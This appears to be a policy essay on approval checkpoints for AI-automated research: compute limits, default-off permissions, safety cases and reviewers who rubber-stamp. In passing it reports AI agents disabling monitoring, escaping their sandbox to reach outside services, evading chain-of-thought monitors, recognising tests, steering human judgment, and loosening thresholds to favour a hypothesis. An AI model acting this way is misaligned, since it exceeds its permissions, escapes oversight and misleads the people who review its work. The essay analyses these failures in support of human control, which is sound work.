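Pistillo and colleagues also want to track agents' access to training runs and to evaluation suites, the sets of tests companies use to judge models. This access separates an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips from one that can shape how the next model is trained and tested. However, a checkpoint triggered only by this access would miss indirect influence. Agents already generate and filter training data, so an agent with no access to a training run may still control the text that the run uses. A team could also give one agent access and let ten others send it instructions. Pistillo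 and colleagues therefore propose measuring permissions for groups of agents that can coordinate, as well as for single agents.

Another option is to require approval whenever somebody removes a human review step. This would cover changes that use no extra compute or new model, such as letting agents merge code that no person has read. It would not cover a step that stays in place while people review less and less. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the number of flags doubled and people still read 50, the share would halve without anyone removing a step. A team could also replace approval before an action with notification afterwards and still call it review. The rule should therefore specify how much people review and when, as well as whether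 a review step exists.

Measured acceleration of progress is the trigger closest to what people fear, which is research moving too fast for anyone to follow. But acceleration takes time to show up in measurements, and the measurements don't show which permission caused it. A company can also influence the result by choosing the benchmarks, the comparison period and whether to count unreleased models.

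OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes another measure, perplexity, as part of a shared standard for capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations.

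The measure is a single number that companies could compute easily, but only if they agreed on the text and how to divide it into units. If the test text leaked into a company's training data, its model's score would also be misleadingly good. Here, though, a company would want a worse score, so it would be more likely to game the measure by reporting an older or weaker version of the model. Like the existing frameworks, the measure would also miss cases where a company gives the same model more freedom.

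Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks research automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. They count lists of AI permissions among the easiest metrics for companies to start with. Compute limits, access rights and review steps are settings that somebody has to change, so a company can hold each change until an approver has reviewed it. Automation levels and acceleration can only be measured afterwards, so they seem better suited to reopening approvals the company has already given.

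### Small steps and misleading averages

Many companies would want to exempt minor changes from approval, which is reasonable but creates a loophole. Suppose only increases above 10% need approval. A team could raise its agents' budget by 9%, wait a week and do it again. After ten increases, the budget would be 2.37 times its original size (1.09¹⁰) without any approval. The team needn't be acting in bad faith, since each increase might have had a good reason.

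Measuring each increase from the last approved level, rather than the current one, prevents small increases from adding up to a large one without approval. Suppose the exemption is 10% and the head of research has approved 1,000 chip-hours. A 9% increase to 1,090 needs no approval. A second 9% increase, to 1,188, would put the budget 18.8% above the approved level, so it needs her approval. Without further approval, *n* small increases can multiply the budget by no more than 1.1 under this rule, but by almost 1.1ⁿ if each is measured from the current level.

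The limit also has to cover the total budget across all agents. If a team runs twice as many agents with the same budget each, the total doubles without triggering a per-agent limit. An approver can also end up allowing a large increase through a series of small ones. Ten increases of 20% multiply the budget by 6.2, though each looks modest compared with the previous budget. A request should therefore show both the increase since the first approval and the increase since the latest one.

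Another problem is that an average can hide a line of research in which agents lead every step. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research with five tasks each, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks. If the 26 are spread fairly evenly, agents lead one or two tasks in every line and people still do or direct the rest. But agents could also lead all five tasks in one line, from choosing the experiments to interpreting the results, and 21 tasks across the other 19 lines. The company would report that AI leads 26% of its research in both cases.

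If that line were about making models better at research, it could matter more than the other 19 combined. A company-wide trigger of, say, 30% would miss it. A company could instead trigger a checkpoint with the flag that Pistillo and colleagues propose for such lines, and require approval before agents take over the last task that a person still leads.

### Decisions reserved for people

For some decisions, a company could skip thresholds and always require a person to decide. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a taxonomy of such decisions. Besides the authorizations described earlier, such as starting a costly training run, it could cover scaling up experiments, basing further development on a particular version of a model, pausing development on safety grounds, and retiring or replacing models.

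Existing descriptions of AI research don't list the decisions that should trigger a checkpoint. Epoch AI's taxonomy includes decisions about which experiment to run next, whether to commit large amounts of compute and what goes into the main model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. They also report that Anthropic is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not yet specified which ones.

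A list of reserved decisions has to define "costly" and "large" with numbers, which brings back the problem of small steps. The company also needs a way to stop agents from making reserved decisions anyway. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled, a decision that would belong on the list. They want companies to disclose every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. Removing an item from the list should probably be a reserved decision too.

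### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy already has a trigger based on measured acceleration, which is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In autumn 2026, the company's progress was close enough to this threshold that people disagreed about whether it had been reached.

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and since October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

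Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI use accounted for about 80% of it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a far higher number from Anthropic's staff. Users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. If a company used such polls to trigger a checkpoint, the wording of the question would determine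 whether the checkpoint was triggered long ago or never.

The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure was much higher because it added data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders therefore can't tell from public releases whether the trigger has been met.

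Given the 80% figure, whether the threshold has been met depends on how it is read. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.72. The total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's share amounted to a doubling. On a looser reading, a doubled pace that is mostly due to AI is enough, and METR's central estimate already meets that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't presenting its official finding, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data don't establish whether the threshold has been crossed on either reading.

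The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software can grade automatically, rather than extending to "messy" ones. Progress before October 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. Members of METR's team disagreed among themselves. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

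Outside readers can't do much to resolve this because of Anthropic's redactions. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic gives to safety work dropped out of the assessment partway through. That is a serious loss for anyone deciding whether to allow more automation, because doubled progress is less worrying if safety research has grown with it, and the check would have provided some independent evidence of whether it had. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

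Anthropic's own statements are hard to reconcile. In its original share-offering filing, from October, the company wrote that much of its evidence on acceleration came from "lagging indicators", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. In an amended filing, it said that it might soon reach the threshold and had not identified any current model as past it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Zinner reads the filing of 10 November as a decision that the threshold had been met, but Pistillo and colleagues, writing later in the month, still describe it as something that may happen soon. A trigger doesn't work well if careful readers of the company's own documents can't agree on whether it has been met.

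In the amended filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed significant acceleration right away and might not notice future acceleration in time. This is a good reason to set the trigger well below a dangerous level. The baseline should also stay fixed. A company that always compared its pace with the previous year's could speed up by 1.9 times two years running and reach 3.6 times its original pace without ever recording a doubling.

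Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for the security projects, logging, testing and Risk Reports described earlier, and agents keep all their permissions. The 2025 version was stricter about timing. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that, under that version, the company would have started adding new security protections before rolling out a model that could replace an entry-level researcher or cause too much acceleration.

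Anthropic is considering another update, meant to preserve human control over frontier model development. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic adds approval requirements, it will be designing the checkpoint around the time it reaches the trigger, when agents are already doing most of the work.

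### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

OpenAI has been clearer about whether its trigger was met. In the system card for its November models, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. It described Astra as its first externally deployed model to reach High, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

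OpenAI then released the model. It reported applying its strongest safeguards yet and tightening internal security against misuse and the models' own misaligned behaviour. By then it was already using both models internally. The quoted passages do not indicate that the rating reduced what research agents could do without asking. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for openly admitting the rating but doubts the safeguards would be enough if it really mattered.

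In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before acting. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both results are directly relevant to OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds, because the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model. If a team at OpenAI had to request more autonomy for agents running on GPT-6.2 Astra, its evidence should start with those two results.

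## Default-off permissions and the burden of proof

If nobody reaches a decision on the 3,000 chip-hour budget, the outcome depends on the default. The head of research might read the whole file, including the tests that went badly, and still be unable to tell whether the agents would misuse the budget. Or she might be on holiday, with nobody reading the file. In both cases, the agents get the larger budget under a default-on rule, which approves a request unless somebody objects, and keep the old one under a default-off rule.

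OpenAI has used a restrictive default for some running agents since August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert appears to show a serious security violation, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff don't have to prove that an agent did anything wrong before pausing it.

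The company also acted before it was certain about its Astra model. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company then extended the alert rule to all use of Astra with tools. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have spent 25 days under weaker monitoring. This is only one case, though, and a company has more reason to publicise caution that turned out to be justified.

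### Producing evidence and persuading the approver

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the question to be worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that has it loses if the decision-maker remains unsure. One party often has both burdens, but a rule can assign them to different parties.

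For research agents, the company has to produce the evidence because hardly anyone else has it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no systematic reporting by frontier labs on how much of their research is done by AI or how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments. A regulator who had to prove danger without that information would usually fail. The imbalance is smaller inside a company, but a team lead still knows better than the head of research which tests her team never ran.

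A default-off rule also puts the burden of persuasion on the team. Altman and Brockman's proposal for capability thresholds would put the same burden on AI companies, although OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. OpenAI's evidence so far would be hard for an outside approver to use. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI calculated its published perplexity scores with internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

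A rule also needs a standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, US courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not (preponderance of the evidence). They require "clear and convincing" evidence for some more serious decisions, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction. Courts generally avoid putting numbers on the two higher standards, but commentators often suggest about 75% for the middle one and 90% or more for the highest.

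Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This wording is default-off, but it does not specify who has to be persuaded or how sure they must be. The company suggests that international standards could define high-quality evidence.

### How sure an approver should be

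An approver can work out a standard from what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a step is harmful, *B* the benefit of approving it if it is harmless, and *L* the loss if it is harmful, both measured against refusing. The expected value of approval is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The approver therefore needs to be more than *L* / (*B* + *L*) confident that the step is harmless. The legal comparisons in the table are loose.

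| Loss relative to benefit | Highest acceptable probability of harm | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence |
| 3 times | 25% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| 19 times | 5% | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| 999 times | 0.1% | Stricter than any of these |

For the chip-hour budget, *B* is the value of having the larger budget now rather than after another month of tests, since a team that fails to persuade the head of research can ask again. *B* is usually much smaller than the total value of the budget. *L* might be a few weeks of wasted chip time, or something far worse if agents used the budget to practise evading safeguards. A spending cap and a reliable way to stop the runs both lower *L*. Irreversible steps have a higher *L* and so need better evidence.

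These values may change as research speeds up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full research automation. This assumes that returns to research effort stay as high as historical data suggest and that no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, a 90-day review would delay as much progress as a two-and-a-half-year review would today, but people would also have less time to notice and undo a harmful step. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

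The same reasoning can compare defaults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 requests for more autonomy are harmful. Reviewers judge 60% of each kind correctly and can't reach a conclusion on the rest, which leaves 4 harmful and 36 harmless requests undecided. A default-on rule lets the 4 harmful steps through, while a default-off rule delays the 36 harmless ones. Default-off is better if 4*L* is greater than 36*B*, which means one harmful step does more harm than nine delays. The approval formula gives the same threshold, because 4 of the 40 undecided requests are harmful, so *p* is 10%, which equals *B* / (*B* + *L*) when *L* is nine times *B*.

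In this example, an inconclusive review doesn't help the approver distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because it is equally common for both. In practice, harmful requests are probably harder to assess, especially if an agent is hiding something. If reviews were inconclusive for 70% of the harmful requests, 7 would be undecided, and default-off would be better if a harmful step were more than about five times as bad as a delay.

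The default should also affect how much evidence teams collect. Under default-on, a team gains little by resolving a reviewer's doubts, because it gets the permission even if they remain. Suppose default-off leads teams to collect better evidence and the inconclusive share falls from 40% to 20%. Default-off would then delay 18 harmless requests, compared with the 4 harmful ones allowed under default-on, and the break-even point would drop to four and a half delays.

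Neither default helps when reviewers confidently approve something harmful. The example assumes that this never happens, which is generous.

### What happened when US chemicals law changed its default

The US changed the default for new chemicals in 2016. Until then, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start production if the agency took no action in that time.

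The law didn't require companies to test a chemical before notifying the EPA. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without test data. Manufacturers therefore had little duty to produce evidence, and they didn't have to persuade the EPA that a chemical was safe.

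GAO found that EPA reviews had led to some action to reduce risks for about 3,600 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or roughly 11%. Many of the rest were no doubt harmless, but the figures don't show how many EPA had good reason to think safe and how many it knew too little about to challenge.

Since the 2016 amendments, a company has had to wait for the agency to make an affirmative finding on each new chemical. If the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that restricts or prohibits the chemical. The 90-day deadline remains, but if the agency misses it, the company gets its fee back and must keep waiting.

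A backlog formed quickly. The agency said that about 600 chemicals were awaiting review in early 2017, roughly twice its normal caseload, and announced that August that it had cleared the excess. But GAO reported in 2023 that from 2017 to 2022 the agency had typically finished fewer than 10% of new-chemical reviews within the required 90 days, and attributed this partly to poor workforce planning.

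The agency continued to approve chemicals under the new default, but slow reviews hurt applicants much more than before. Under the old rule, an overworked reviewer could let the 90 days run out and the company lost nothing, while the public bore any risk. Under the new one, the same overwork held up production, even of chemicals that would have passed easily. In the 100-request example, default-off delays only the requests that reviewers can't resolve, but a real reviewing body with too few staff delays nearly everything.

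These figures don't show whether the change was worth it, because nobody can count the illnesses that stricter review prevented. A delay can also do harm if it keeps an older, more dangerous chemical in use. An AI company considering the same change should at least hire and train its reviewers first.

The original law also left around 62,000 chemicals already in commerce outside the new-chemical reviews. A company would have a similar gap if it applied default-off only to future requests, because agents would keep every permission people had casually given them. OpenAI partly avoided this gap after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Help Net Security reported in mid-August that many Astra workloads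 were still waiting for more secure environments, and that the higher standards had caused significant costs and delays.

### Safety cases as evidence

The chemicals agency could at least ask for standard toxicity tests. There is no comparable test for whether AI agents can safely run their own experiments, so the company has to explain why its evidence supports the permission it wants. This explanation is called a safety case, a tool that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries.

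A safety case for the larger chip-hour budget would start with a claim such as "Agents on this project can spend 3,000 chip-hours a week without unacceptable risk." Several narrower claims would support it: agents can't get past the cap, monitoring catches runs with a hidden purpose, and staff can stop any run within an hour. Each claim would need its own evidence and stated assumptions, so that a reviewer could challenge a specific step. If monitoring had failed for two days in May and nobody had noticed, the monitoring claim would be in doubt even if every other test went well.

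In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to prepare "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubts they can easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power.

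The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the proposal calls for several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case, and for each to be able to veto the run. The proposal also calls for the managers in charge of the run to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

A veto is weaker than a default-off rule if a run can go ahead when a manager who hasn't opened the file stays silent. Requiring every manager to sign would fix that. The same guidelines have a better rule for runs that have already started, which should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

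The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. That would exclude most decisions about research agents. By November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. The company admits that its new requirements slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. So OpenAI's reviews can end in rejection, at least for a public release.

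### Whether anyone can prove that agents are safe

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research shows what a safety case for internal agents might have to establish. Apollo will examine four claims, quoted by Mowshowitz: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

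Most of these are claims that something doesn't happen. The approval rule requires the team to show only that the probability of harm is low enough for a particular permission over a limited period. Evidence can show this, as it does in drug approval, even though no number of tests can prove that an agent will never misuse its budget.

Suppose agents complete *n* independent test runs without a serious violation. If the true violation rate is *r*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on *r* of about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the head of research can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. That may be enough for small experiments that somebody can stop. But a rate just under 1% would still mean up to about ten violations per thousand runs, which is far too many if one of them could disable the company's monitoring.

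The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as they do at work. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 30 of the 300 runs are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. Nobody knows the actual percentage exactly. The situations where an agent would gain most from misbehaving could also be the hardest to imitate convincingly, so even the 30 informative runs might not include them.

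To address this, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking a run. They also recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders. If graders penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing them down, and monitors would lose a useful warning. These precautions are sensible, but a threshold for test recognition only works if the developer can detect recognition even when the model doesn't mention it.

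Some evidence depends less on whether a model behaves naturally. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from the research environment, escape its security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. These models know their job is to break out, so recognising the test isn't a problem in itself. If they repeatedly fail, that is good evidence that the barriers work, unless the models are deliberately holding back.

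A similar problem arises when agents help prepare the evidence. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents could falsify the results of safety experiments. They advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A second model's summary of the safety case is therefore a weak independent check unless someone has established that the second model is trustworthy.

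In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that safety cases will rest on unprincipled judgments and that heavy pressure to continue will get dangerous models through. He adds that blocking only dangerous deployments may come too late and would miss other risks, such as the theft of research ideas that bad actors could use.

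If Westover is right about the theory, a strict default-off rule means continuing to refuse permission. The loss from a model that escapes human control is so large that the approval formula would require more confidence than any existing test can provide. Westover doubts that a company would keep refusing for years, and his pessimism seems reasonable. His argument is weaker against small permissions. A team can make a decent case for agents that run 50-chip-hour experiments on an isolated cluster, because the case can depend on those limits rather than on trusting the agents. Nobody could make a comparable case today for letting agents design the next frontier model unsupervised.

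### Letting agents earn more autonomy

One way to get better evidence is graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. Agents might begin by proposing training runs that a researcher approves or refuses one at a time. After 300 proposals, she looks at how many she refused and why. If she refused none for safety reasons and the agents stayed within their instructions, the head of research might let them start runs of up to 10 chip-hours without approval, and later up to 50.

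OpenAI took a similar approach to training in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The company got some evidence about the large run this way without having to start it.

A track record is evidence only about conditions like those in which the agents earned it. Three hundred incident-free 10-chip-hour runs are weak evidence about a 5,000-chip-hour run, and weaker still about a new model or a group of agents that can coordinate. The agents may also have behaved well because they were closely supervised. Each increase in permissions should therefore be small enough that behaviour at the previous stage helps predict behaviour at the next, and a replacement model should have to earn most of its predecessor's autonomy for itself.

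Someone must also decide whether to move to the next stage. If software raises the limit automatically after 300 clean runs, the agents receive more autonomy unless somebody intervenes, and the company has built a default-on system. A clean record should entitle the team to a review, as an expiring permission does.

### Delayed safety work and relabelled requests

Default-off rules also delay safety research. An agent might need to start hundreds of runs to find weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and a month's delay would leave those weaknesses in place for another month. The approval formula can account for this, since the benefit *B* includes any harm that the work would prevent. Safety work still needs review, because an agent looking for weaknesses in monitoring also learns how to evade it.

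OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment workloads when it moved its research into more secure environments. That seems better than exempting them, which would encourage teams to relabel their requests. Dean Ball's point about alignment and interpretability suggests that a project that makes models easier to understand may also make them more capable. A team could honestly describe such a project either way, and would naturally choose the description that got a quicker answer.

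Measurable limits are harder to get around than statements of purpose. US chemicals law has a shorter review for substances made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year, and an inspector can check the quantity without knowing what the manufacturer intends. An AI company could offer a two-day review for any request that stays below a fixed compute limit and gives agents no access to monitoring code or the next model's training data. As with compute budgets, the limit would have to apply to the combined total of a team's requests.

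Reviewers can abuse a default-off rule too, because they can block a request by ignoring it. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider safety requirements for continued AI development, but they warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Inside a company, a manager could similarly hold up a rival team's research.

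Written reasons and a deadline would make this harder. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to someone more senior while the permission stays off. If a missed deadline granted the permission instead, a reviewer could approve a request by doing nothing, as the chemicals agency could before 2016.

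## When reviewers approve without judging

Under a default-off rule, a request that nobody answers does not go through, but a reviewer can still say yes to everything. The head of research could sign the 3,000 chip-hour request after reading only its first paragraph, and the record might look much the same as if she had spent two days on the evidence. Rubber-stamping means giving formal approval without independently judging the proposal. Conscientious people do it too, mostly because they have far more to check than they have time for and the agent's account of its own work is convincing.

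### More output than anyone can read

At Anthropic, people review about 50 of the 100,000 weekly flags, which cover only one or two in every thousand transcripts. From this, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so safety reviewers read at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that people reviewed between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did).

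These shares exclude researchers' reviews of their own agents' work. A low share can be adequate if the 50 transcripts are the right ones, but there is little evidence on whether they are. AI systems filter and summarise the flags before a person sees them. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or of the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

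Hiring more reviewers would only partly solve the problem. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equation, and Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through the output. Nobody had to read it all because software could check the final proof, but no software can check whether an agent's plan for next month's experiments is wise.

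Human review can also be too slow. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped, even though that reviewer had only one alert to handle. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to clear them. They would surely work faster in an emergency, but to finish within a week they would have to work a hundred times as fast.

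Some records go unread until something else draws attention to them. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter is a critic's account, but the dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

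Open-source projects offer a better view of how review changes as output grows. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed code changes from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But in the changes people did review, comments per line fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate where no AI use was detected and 36% where it was.

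So the formal review step remained, but reviewers commented less relative to the amount of code. By a rough calculation, they wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. There may be an innocent explanation, such as AI-written code being wordier or having fewer small mistakes to point out. For accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the review rate also fell, from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though the drop was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

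Frontier companies don't publish comparable figures, but their staff describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Experts who follow the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers, whom a hospital would have trusted most to overrule the computer, became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool, though six people is a small group.

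*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic experiment published in October 2026, tested this with AI agents and research decisions. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

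Each analyst made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, one was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of input. The others were how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. For every choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and didn't tell the analyst. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it.

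The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports the rate for each choice, from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the productivity measure. Analysts picked a given option about 86% of the time when the coin toss had the agent favour it and 14% when the toss had the agent oppose it, a difference of about 72 percentage points.

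Having an opinion beforehand helped only a little. Analysts who had already stated a preference dropped it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent swayed them about as much as it swayed those who admitted its leading role. A company therefore can't find out by asking its approvers whether they are rubber-stamping.

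Both options were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent hadn't made a mistake, and the 86% figure doesn't show that people would accept a bad proposal as readily. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered one task and that the researchers had deliberately set the agents up to favour an option. Working with an agent may also have helped analysts avoid serious errors of method. Three of the 50 analysts with agents made such errors, compared with six of the 11 without, although the second group was less experienced.

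The agent's preference had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. With roughly 25 analysts on each side, an 18-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the analysts having numerical results by then and a fixed threshold to compare them with, an improvement of 3–4%. This is a good reason to write approval criteria before an agent makes its case. Such criteria aren't a complete solution, because the choices about method could have changed the numbers that the analysts compared with the threshold.

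### Summaries by the system under review

A busy approver will usually read the summary first and sometimes nothing else. Two recent experiments give reason to worry about relying on summaries written by agents.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared agents' analyses of the same data with and without a stated belief in their instructions. The belief barely changed the distribution of numerical estimates. In its written conclusions, however, one agent complied almost completely with the push to find support for the hypothesis, and in one run it loosened its own threshold to make a weak result count. A reviewer would have found almost nothing wrong in the numbers alone, and would have had to compare them with the written conclusion to see that they didn't support it.

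Numbers can be unreliable too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. This was partly because they tried various analyses and tended to report the ones that fitted their belief, each of which could look sound on its own.

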